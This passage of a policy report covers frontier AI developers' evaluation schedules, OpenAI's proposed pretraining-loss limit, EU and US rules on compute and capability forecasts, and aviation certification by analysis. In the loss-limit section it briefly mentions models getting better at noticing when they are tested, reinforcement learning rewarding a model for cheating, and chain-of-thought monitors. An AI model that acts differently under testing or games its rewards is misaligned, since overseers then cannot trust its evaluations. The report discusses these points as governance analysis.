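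When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it did not discuss the fourfold rule, but it explained why it had rebuilt the whole policy. It said the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

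More frequent evaluations would not have solved that problem. Checkpoints determine when a company evaluates a model, but by 2026 Anthropic was struggling to tell from its evaluations whether a model was dangerous. In February 2026, it acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

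### Did the changes weaken the schedule?

Critics can point out that each change gave Anthropic more discretion. It missed a three-month deadline and then adopted a six-month one. It could not establish a sixfold buffer and then removed the requirement. A company that promises to test after a fourfold rise in effective compute clearly breaks its promise if it doesn't, but one that promises to test "regularly", or when a model is "significantly" better, decides for itself what the promise means. It would have to decide just before a release, when commercial pressure is strongest.

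The consequences of a bad result have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that under the first policy, Anthropic would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In version 3.0, the firm commitments to delay depend largely on what competitors are doing. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. A bad result from even a well-timed evaluation may therefore now lead to a published risk analysis instead of a pause.

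The developers can reasonably reply that fixed multiples are hard to apply because, as the earlier example showed, a small error in the loss can greatly change the efficiency multiplier. Measurements that uncertain would make a twofold rule hard to apply, and even under a fourfold rule, honest engineers could disagree about whether an evaluation was due. Settling that question, or repeating quick tests every three months, would take time away from developing better tests. When OpenAI's first framework appeared, thezvi warned that a company could treat its safety requirements as boxes to tick, which would destroy their value. A fixed multiple encourages this, because a fourfold rule requires a new evaluation after a 4.1-fold rise in effective compute but not after a 3.9-fold rise.

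At historical rates of progress, Anthropic's current schedule is not obviously looser than the old one. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the fourfold rise used in the old schedule takes almost seven months, while the current schedule requires a Risk Report at least every six months. Anthropic also reports test results in the system card it publishes with each new model.

A calendar rule becomes weaker as progress accelerates, because effective compute grows more between evaluations, while checkpoints set at a multiple of effective compute come sooner. If the pace doubled from 12-fold a year, effective compute would grow by two years' worth in one, or 144-fold. A fourfold checkpoint would then come every 3.3 months, and effective compute would grow 12-fold in the six months that can separate two Risk Reports.

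Anthropic's extra analyses for much stronger models should fill part of that gap, but they are triggered by a public release or by a finding about a model already in internal use. They don't require tests during training, when the weights already exist and could be stolen. The companies' reasons don't rule out keeping an effective-compute multiple as a backstop to catch rapid scaling. Alongside it, a calendar limit and a rule for new training methods would catch improvements that pretraining loss misses.

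One practical advantage of a calendar schedule over the original effective-compute multiples is that outsiders can check it. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has published a Risk Report in the past six months, but no outsider could tell when its effective compute had risen fourfold.

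## Could training loss serve as a shared limit instead?

In November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the last of the three effective-compute multiples, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using a simpler quantity, pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers should compare their models' pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. They would agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring what models do. A company that reached a checkpoint under the earlier rules ran its tests and usually carried on, whereas Pachocki's limit would require it and its competitors to stop.

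### What the limit would measure

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. A program that predicts text can also store it in less space, because a token it gave probability p needs only about −log₂ p bits. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression, and that loss can track this progress whether people or AI systems did the research.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of his figures. The last two columns of the table convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

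| Loss on OpenAI's code | Model or expectation | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 1.43 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | 1.31 |
| 0.76 | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 47% | 1.10 |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | "Further transformative capabilities" | 50 to 51% | 1.01 to 0.98 |

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the paragraph that sets out the limit. Between a loss of 0.70 and 0.68, Pachocki also expects current alignment audits to work less well and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested or trained. One milestone that might lift the first limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on a second limit and a second milestone.

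Pachocki got the range by extrapolating from recent progress. He wrote that he did not know what the new capabilities would be, and that developers might not be testing for them yet. Mowshowitz quotes a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This unpredictability is an argument for a loss limit, since a capability threshold covers only the dangers that someone has thought to test for. But it also makes any particular limit hard to defend against a company that wants a slightly lower one.

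*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki raised himself. Companies' losses are hard to compare, loss is little help in deciding which evaluations to act on, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows its floor. The unknown floor makes it hard to tell how large a step in compute the limit allows. Suppose loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.15, as in the invented reference curve used earlier. If the floor is 0.60, lowering loss from 0.76 to 0.68 halves the part that training can reduce, which takes about 100 times the compute. If the floor is 0.30, the same reduction takes about 3.6 times the compute.

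### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast

OpenAI measured the 13 models on code from its own codebase. The notes page *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff calling this code their best held-out text because it has never been available outside the company.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the results, leaving out an unreleased model that OpenAI had plotted. The lines give the two rates mentioned earlier, a fall of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer would take about three years to get from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's range at the earlier rate, and about five months at the later one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the curve as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving.

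The size of the break depends on how one draws the earlier trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range for the acceleration as four- to tenfold. A straight line from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 falls by 0.039 a year, which makes the later fall only four times as fast.

Some of the break may come from the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. But all 13 models were tested on the same text, so an unrepresentative sample is unlikely to explain a fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 on its own. Ord also pointed out that newer models are trained more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on code. In the open models that Ivanov studied, losses on code, web text and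 a third mix of texts were strongly correlated, so this bias may be modest.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published curve may not correct for the change. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.861 per old token. The real improvement after GPT-4 would then be about 0.05, even though the curve is nearly flat there.

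gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the break without any new source of progress. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its research continued and its supply of chips grew. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then train larger models in quick succession. Five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 on gw's estimate, enough for a large run of three or four months. gw considers this the explanation that any other has to beat, and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

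The explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone. If AI systems are speeding up the research, the fast decline could continue. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that he expects AI to contribute to them.

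Anthropic's curve partly supports gw. The company's loss fell by about 0.025 a year between February 2025 and April 2026, and by about 0.043 a year from then until November. That is less than a twofold acceleration, calculated from only three models. METR also found Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, and noted that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. So OpenAI, which had stalled, shows the sharper break. But Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster without a comparable two-year stall, which suggests that OpenAI's backlog is only part of the explanation.

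Capability indices, however, show no break in early 2026. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a possible explanation in a research note on 5 December. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll's summary, a model's score depends on both its base loss and how well it uses a long output, for instance to reason step by step. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index let models write at length, so they reflect both. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. On this account, better use of output could have kept the indices rising while loss was flat, and lower loss could have contributed more of the rise in 2026.

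If they are right, a limit on loss would restrict only one of two routes to higher scores, and OpenAI has already made rapid progress through the other.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He values loss for research and forecasting, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, since large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability scores while barely changing it. Developers could also game it easily. And a limit on pretraining would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica notes, has its own alignment problems. For example, it can reward a model for cheating.

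Kaplan does not reject loss altogether, but he wants a more complete system for pacing AI development that would make up for these weaknesses. Its aim would be to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

Ivanov found that, at a fixed loss, open models' scores rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov adds that halving it might be worthwhile, or even the right amount. But the estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve both pre-training and post-training. Under a limit, they would move people and chips to post-training, so the slowdown would probably be smaller.

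The concern about gaming is unusual because developers would want their models to look less capable than they are. Larsen and colleagues and Ivanov both give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. A less conspicuous trick would be to train a model to reserve 9 percent of its probability for a meaningless token. Every other probability would shrink by 9 percent, which adds 0.094 to the loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.68 would measure 0.77. The developer could block the token whenever someone used the model, without losing any performance.

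An auditor who saw the model's full probabilities could catch that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones. Davidmanheim accepts that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues think a specific number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They conclude that even a simple limit that stops anyone from training a model with a lower loss for the next few months would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development.

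### Research under a limit

A limit on finished models does not stop anyone from discovering better ways to train them. Zach Stein-Perlman objected in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that developers would keep accumulating better algorithms. If China then stole them, the developers would probably abandon the limit at once. Kaplan raised a similar concern, that laboratories could use the waiting time to improve their methods.

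In an example from Anthropic's current policy, better algorithms triple effective compute each year. If research continued at that pace during a one-year limit, the first training run afterwards would get three times as much effective compute from the same chips. gw's account of OpenAI describes something similar happening by accident, when two years of research reached the models within months. The jump between tested models after such a limit could be larger than under steady development.

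There are reasonable replies. A method that works in small models may fail in large ones, so researchers who cannot train beyond the limit would be unable to prove some of their ideas. They would also have weaker AI assistants, since the most capable models would not exist yet. Pachocki proposed successive limits based on loss "and other measurements", which could allow for rules on research and post-training. OpenAI employees told critics that the company had not made a specific proposal.

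Instead of a loss limit, Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute, which also limits experiments, or require a delay before developers deploy a new model. Amodei's suggested waiting period would restrict the use of new models to build better ones. Davidmanheim would begin by stopping all training until there are agreed rules. Each of these would affect research more directly than a loss limit, but would also burden the companies more. A loss limit also has the advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the data it would need.

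### Comparing losses between companies

Anthropic's internal model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.225, less than a third of the 0.76 that Pachocki associates with OpenAI's results in mathematics. The companies use different tokenizers and different text, so the lower loss does not mean that Anthropic's model predicts text better.

Suppose three models predict the same 100 bytes of code. One byte holds one ordinary English letter. Models A and C use a tokenizer that splits the code into 25 tokens, and model B uses one that splits it into 40. A model's probability for the whole passage is the product of its probabilities for successive tokens, and its total loss is the negative logarithm of that product.

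| Model | Tokens | Total loss | Loss per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 25 | 18 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

A and B are equally good at predicting the code, but a limit of 0.70 per token would stop B's developer and leave A's free to continue. C is the best of the three, and it too would pass. Loss per byte removes the difference between A and B and puts C first, because the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer. (A tokenizer can sometimes cut the same text in more than one way, which leaves a small error.)

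Davidmanheim complained that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, so a loss limit that didn't adjust for this would have made its models look much closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the adjustment was not hard. They were right about the arithmetic, but Davidmanheim answered that a company acting in good faith would not leave its competitors to ask for the adjustment.

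The test text is a harder problem. Tokenizer differences could account for the whole gap between 0.225 and 0.76 only if OpenAI's tokens were more than three times as long, so much of the gap probably comes from the text. Computer code contains many predictable stretches, such as indentation, closing brackets and copied licence notices, which lower the average loss unless they are removed. A model also predicts a line better when given more of the file that precedes it. A shared rule would have to specify the formatting and the amount of preceding text as well as the test passages.

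A shared loss limit would also have to account for differences in training data, which led Patel and Han to compare models by benchmark scores instead of loss. Ivanov's study suggests a partial remedy. It compared open models from several developers by their tokenizer-adjusted loss on nine datasets written after the models' training data ended. Losses on mixes of the datasets agreed better than losses on single ones, so a broad mix would be a safer basis for a limit than one company's code.

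### Loss or effective compute?

Effective compute calculated from pretraining loss adds no information about the model beyond the loss itself. A limit on loss avoids the conversion into compute, so nobody has to extrapolate a reference curve to a scale where the old method has never been run. But a loss of 0.70 has no obvious meaning, whereas a fourfold rise in effective compute at least measures how far a model has moved from the last one tested.

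| | Pretraining loss | Effective compute from loss | Effective compute from capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains it captures | Pretraining scale, data and methods | The same | Also post-training, tools and reasoning, if the tests allow them |
| Before training | Forecast from smaller models | Planned compute times an estimated multiplier | Less certain forecast |
| During training | Continuous | Continuous, through the reference curve | Only after testing an intermediate model |
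| What an outside checker needs | The pretrained model and unseen text | The same, plus the reference curve | The finished model, the tests and reference results |

Loss is the easiest of the three to act on during a run, because the developer sees it constantly and can stop when it reaches the limit. But the rule would need to specify the learning rate. A developer could train at a high learning rate, stop just above the limit, then lower the rate and bring the model under the limit with little extra training. The rule should therefore apply to a copy of the model that has completed this final training at a lower rate.

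Forecast errors also matter less for a fixed limit on loss than for a multiple of effective compute. At a loss of 0.70, a 1 percent error is 0.007, or about 16 days of progress at the rate METR measured for 2026. By contrast, for the invented 500-billion-parameter model, a 1 percent change in loss corresponded to a sixfold change in effective compute.

No outsider can currently check either company's curve. Pretrained models are among the developers' most valuable secrets, and OpenAI's test text is private code that it could hardly share with a competitor. An independent auditor could write new test text, keep it secret, and measure each model's loss on it inside the developer's data centre, reporting only the loss per byte. The auditor would still need to know that the developer had presented its best pretrained model, and would have to replace the text whenever it leaked.

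## What do laws ask developers to predict before training ends?

A shared limit on loss is still only a proposal, and lawmakers have mostly relied on raw training compute. The European Union also asks some developers to predict their models' capabilities and risks, and an early version of a 2024 California bill would have done the same.

### Compute forecasts in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and treats such a model as posing *systemic risk*. The model's provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

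The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the criterion "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a provider can be expected to know. Developers allocate their chips before a large pretraining run, so they should estimate its total compute before it starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, they must keep tracking their actual and expected compute in case the model exceeds the threshold later. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

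The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. For the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model, the provider could use the usual rule of thumb and report 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could instead multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed it expects to achieve. At 40 percent of full speed, the 20,000 A100 chips would take about 40 weeks to complete the run, compared with 16 weeks at full speed.

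The estimate has to cover more than pretraining:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Evaluations and other diagnostic work |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training any existing weights built into the model | Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one |
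| | Exploratory research that only teaches the staff something |

Suppose a developer plans to use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning and 10²⁴ for generating private synthetic text. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer must notify, although pretraining alone would have stayed below the threshold.

The right-hand column leaves out much of what raises a model's efficiency multiplier. If a developer spent a year on experiments and found a training recipe as effective as tripling the compute, that improvement would not raise its next model's compute count. The EU forecast therefore covers raw compute, not effective compute.

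The guidelines accept an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. A run estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore take 1.17 × 10²⁵ and still be within the accepted error, which is one reason for the continued monitoring. A 30 percent margin is very precise compared with capability forecasts. On the invented line used earlier to calculate margins, a 30 percent error in compute would move the predicted score by less than 2 points, compared with the 11-point gap between the forecast and its upper bound.

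A developer that trained a model only for its own researchers could argue that it has no duty to notify, because the Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, and the guidelines refer to companies training models "with a view to" doing so. That would leave a gap, since the weights of such a model would be just as valuable to a thief.

These rules changed little in 2026. In July the European Union adopted a regulation that amends Articles 50 and 56 of the Act but none of the articles between them, which contain the compute threshold and the duty to notify. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, says the obligations for general-purpose models continue to apply and the EU's AI Office has gained new enforcement powers. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. The threshold may still change, since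 the Commission can adjust it without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission's priorities for the year included reviewing it.

### Using a capability forecast to contest the classification

The EU lets a provider use capability forecasts to argue that its model should not fall under the systemic-risk rules even though it will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines tell the provider to include what it knows about the model's "achieved or anticipated capabilities", including "actual or forecasted benchmark results (for example based on scaling analyses)". They strongly advise adding details such as the architecture, number of parameters, training techniques and the tools the model is expected to use.

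The provider has to show that the model will not match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission makes that comparison as of the time of notification. If the provider notifies the Commission just before a 16-week training run, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 4 points during the run, at the recent pace of 14 points a year. A model forecast to match today's leaders would therefore fail the test, even though it would be about 4 points behind the leaders when training ended.

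The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must be strong enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It cannot rely on planned safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The provider's obligations continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider is released from them, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to be substantially wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

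The guidelines give formulas and an error margin for compute, but neither for forecast benchmark scores. They don't specify which benchmarks to use, how far the provider may extrapolate, or whether it should submit a central forecast or an upper bound. A provider could submit the most favourable of several curves that fit its small models' results equally well, and the Commission would have to detect that.

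### Predicting risk under the Code of Practice

The EU's other forecasts are about risk and are in a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can show that it meets the Act's systemic-risk duties. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance some other way.

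Each signatory writes a safety framework with several risk tiers, defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the current model hasn't reached. The signatory then estimates when it can "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The signatory must also state the estimate's assumptions and uncertainties.

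This forecast is by date, so the company doesn't have to say anything about a particular planned run. That makes it easier to produce than a forecast from compute, and probably more robust to new training methods, but less useful for deciding whether to start the run. A company could satisfy the Code by estimating that it will reach the next tier in 9 to 29 months, the range given earlier for a fourfold rise in effective compute from better methods alone, and explaining why.

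Another provision can require signatories to act on such estimates. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. If it is reasonably foreseeable that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting release, and then assess the risks again. They cannot wait for a test to confirm what they foresee. But the provision sets no numerical thresholds for "reasonably foreseeable" or "soon", and the signatory makes the first judgement on both.

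The Code's rule on *trigger points* is its closest equivalent to the companies' old effective-compute checkpoints. Signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at points defined by "time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute, and/or affordances" (affordances are things like access to tools). These tests don't have to meet the Code's full standard of rigour, but a worrying result can lead to a full assessment. The Code doesn't set a compute multiple, so a company could choose a fourfold rise in compute, a monthly test or the end of each training stage, provided that it describes and justifies the choice in its framework. The Code requires a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market, and another when something undermines the last one.

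A signatory has to finalise its framework fairly early, within four weeks of notifying the Commission. If it estimated its compute on the first day of a 16-week training run and notified the Commission two weeks later, the framework would be due by the end of week six, with ten weeks of training left.

When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements made after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. It must also take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". To apply this last factor properly, a company would need to keep a record of its past predictions and their errors, which it could also use to build a conformal interval. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or a minimum number of past cases, but the company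 must explain its margin to the AI Office in the report it submits on each model.

That report also describes the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ in capability and behaviour. Where relevant, it covers much more efficient architectures and new scaling laws that suggest ways of improving models. A regulator who read several such reports could learn of a jump in the efficiency multiplier before the models that benefit from it appeared. Security planning must also account for both the current and expected capabilities of models.

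Samwald and colleagues also allow a company to rely on a model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm; it scores no higher than the older model on any relevant light benchmark, apart from a negligible error; and no known difference in design, tools or safeguards would materially raise the risk. The company can then skip some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access to the model after release. Because the company must have run the benchmarks, it cannot claim this status for a model it has only planned.

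### California's pre-training determination

SB 1047, an earlier bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, allowed almost the same comparison based on predicted performance. It applied to models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or were expected to perform about as well as a model trained at that scale in 2024. Before training, the developer had to work out whether it could make a *positive safety determination*.

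To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to build a weapon that causes mass casualties or to carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and account for modifications after training, including fine-tuning by others.

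The bill specifically allowed a developer to make the determination if the planned model would perform worse on all relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be safe, and would have no greater general capability. The older model could be one below the size threshold that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities, or one with a positive determination of its own. The developer had to certify its reasons to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. If the developer later discovered an honest mistake, it could stay within the law by reporting the error within 30 days and shutting the model down until the developer met the other requirements.

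A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model, but it first had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. After training, it tested the model and could make the determination then.

Critics, many of them open-source developers and start-up investors, objected that nobody can rule out dangerous abilities in a model that does not exist yet, especially after others have fine-tuned it. They also thought the threat of perjury would deter honest developers. The forecasting record supports the first objection. A company training the largest model so far has no stronger model to compare it with, and it would have to show that even the upper end of its forecast stayed well below the danger level. The bill did not define how large a "reasonable" margin was or set an acceptable probability of error. Companies behind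 the frontier could have used the comparison more easily, since their models would often be weaker than ones already on the market.

The determination exempted developers from the bill's other duties, and a developer that could not answer the question could still train its model by taking on those duties. Some critics wrongly treated the determination as a licence to train. The more serious weakness was that developers judged their own forecasts, whereas under the EU guidelines a provider's duties continue until the Commission accepts its argument.

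Amendments that spring renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", made it optional, and made it conditional on reasonable assurance that the model would lack hazardous capabilities. The version that the legislature passed in August dropped the exemption, the perjury penalty and the new agency. Every developer of a covered model would have needed protections and a protocol before training, and would have had to assess the model's dangers before using it for anything beyond training and testing. Developers would still have had to predict mainly compute and cost, since the final bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train.

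Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not single out pre-training forecasts.

### What American rules ask now

The 10²⁶ figure in SB 1047 came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order told companies to report "ongoing or planned activities" to train models above that threshold, along with their security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on activities planned for the next six months. These would have given the federal government advance notice of large training runs, but no estimate of the models' capabilities.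 President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require developers to forecast capabilities, or to run new evaluations when compute or effective compute has grown by some multiple. Its only forward-looking part is the definition of a frontier developer, which includes a company that has started training a model and "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations. The company doesn't have to notify anyone of that intention. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, review it every year, and report on a new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.

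Even so, SB 53 could make a developer's own checkpoint enforceable, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a large developer wrote a fourfold rule into its framework, ignoring the rule would break the law. But the developer could drop the rule whenever it wanted by revising the framework and publishing its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027. New York mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has similar rules and adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of these duties requires developers to forecast capabilities or to test a model when its compute grows by a set multiple. An auditor could check whether a company had kept to such a checkpoint only if the company had set one itself.

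The difference between the European and Californian thresholds now matters because some leading models take less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A developer planning to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to notify the European Commission before training began, but the model would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, however capable the developer expected it to be.

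## How do aviation and nuclear regulators rely on predictions?

Aviation and nuclear regulators accept some predictions in place of tests. A company must show that a new airliner meets hundreds of safety requirements before selling it, some of them at the edge of what the aircraft can survive, and a nuclear power station's operator must show that it would stay safe in accidents that nobody would stage at full size. Regulators set conditions for accepting predictions, and they added several of these after a prediction turned out wrong.

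### Calculation in place of an aircraft test

In *certification by analysis*, a manufacturer shows by calculation that its aircraft meets a requirement, and the regulator accepts the calculation in place of some or all of the usual tests. This is still the exception. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*, write that aircraft certification is fundamentally built on physical testing, and that the aim is to cut some of that testing without reducing safety. This could save a lot of time, since manufacturers typically need 12 to 18 months to fly all the manoeuvres required for certification, as the journalist Keith Button reported in 2022.

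American aviation rules accept calculations under different conditions for flight performance and for strength. For performance, eCFR's *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance* requires tests on an aircraft of the same type, or "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". For strength, the rule in CustomsMobile's *§ 25.307* allows structural analysis only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise, the manufacturer must run tests. Because the strength rule depends on the method's record, even an impressive calculation would not be enough for an entirely new kind of structure. Guidance from the FAA, the US Federal Aviation Administration, says the strength rule's basic intent has not changed since the early 1940s.

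European rules are similar. *CS 25.301 Loads*, from the European Union's aviation regulator (EASA), requires a manufacturer to check its load calculations against measurements in flight unless it can show that its methods are reliable.

Manufacturers have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s. The antenna sits under a smooth cover called a radome, and both regulators accept airflow calculations as proof that adding a radome will not make an already certified aircraft vibrate. Little needs to be predicted, because the aircraft has already flown and only a small part of its surface has changed.

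### How a seat model becomes evidence

Aircraft seats are the most detailed example of this method. To certify a new seat, a manufacturer puts a crash-test dummy in it and tests it on a sled at up to 16 times the force of gravity. The rule behind this test also allows a "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat", as quoted in the FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012). A company that has crash-tested one seat may therefore be able to certify a modified version with a computer model. The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018, last revised in November 2024) lists the conditions. This guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose another method.

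The manufacturer and the FAA first define the *domain*, the range of seats and crash conditions for which the model will serve as evidence. They also agree on which measurements matter and how closely the model must match them. The model should come within 10 percent of the test results on critical quantities such as belt loads, floor loads and permanent bending, unless they agree on another standard before the work begins.

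Next, the manufacturer compares the model with the original crash tests. The guidance distinguishes this *validation* from *calibration*, adjusting a model until it fits the data. A calibrated model may reproduce a test perfectly, but that gives no confidence that it can predict untested conditions. The FAA will not accept a model validated only against another model. It also warns that a model checked only against tests in which nothing broke or bent permanently can't be trusted to predict failure.

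The manufacturer then has to allow for error. In a crash, the compressive load on the dummy's lower spine must not exceed 1,500 pounds. When laboratories repeat the same seat-cushion test, the results vary by about 125 pounds either way. The FAA treats this 250-pound spread as six standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 42 pounds. A one-sided 95 percent margin is 1.645 × 42, or about 69 pounds. The FAA therefore recommends using the model only for designs with a predicted load below 1,430 pounds. This cutoff uses the same kind of upper bound as the prediction intervals discussed earlier.

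If the model has tended to underpredict loads, the limit on predicted loads can drop further. Suppose the dummy's spine load was 1,400 pounds in the validation test and the model predicted 1,350. With the older Hybrid II dummy, the manufacturer subtracts the 50-pound error and can use the model only up to 1,380 pounds. With the newer FAA Hybrid III, the manufacturer doesn't subtract the error. If the same error carried over to a new seat with a predicted load of 1,430 pounds, the expected load would be 1,480, and the probability of staying below the legal limit would be about 68 percent instead of 95.

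The FAA also limits how far the manufacturer can extend the model. Tests on a four-legged seat cannot validate a model of a three-legged one, and a model validated for a forward crash is not thereby validated for a vertical one. Significant changes to how the seat attaches to the floor require new crash tests. The manufacturer must also validate the model again if it runs it on a different version of the software.

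Analysis can justify only a limited reduction in a part's spare strength. A part's *margin of safety* is its strength divided by the load on it, minus one, so a part that can bear 1.4 times its load has a margin of 0.4. If a part starts with a margin of 0.5 or less, a change justified by analysis can remove at most a quarter of that margin, and the final margin must be at least 0.1. A margin of 0.4 could fall to 0.3. If the manufacturer's model predicted a margin of 0.15, the manufacturer would have to test the seat, even if it was very confident in the prediction.

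The first version of the guidance came out in 2003, but few companies used the method in its early years. Farina (2012), in *Los Angeles ACO Experience*, reported that two seat companies had tried it with the FAA's Los Angeles office in the previous two years. They could already deliver a new seat configuration in as little as three months, which left little time to build and validate a model.

### The A380 wing

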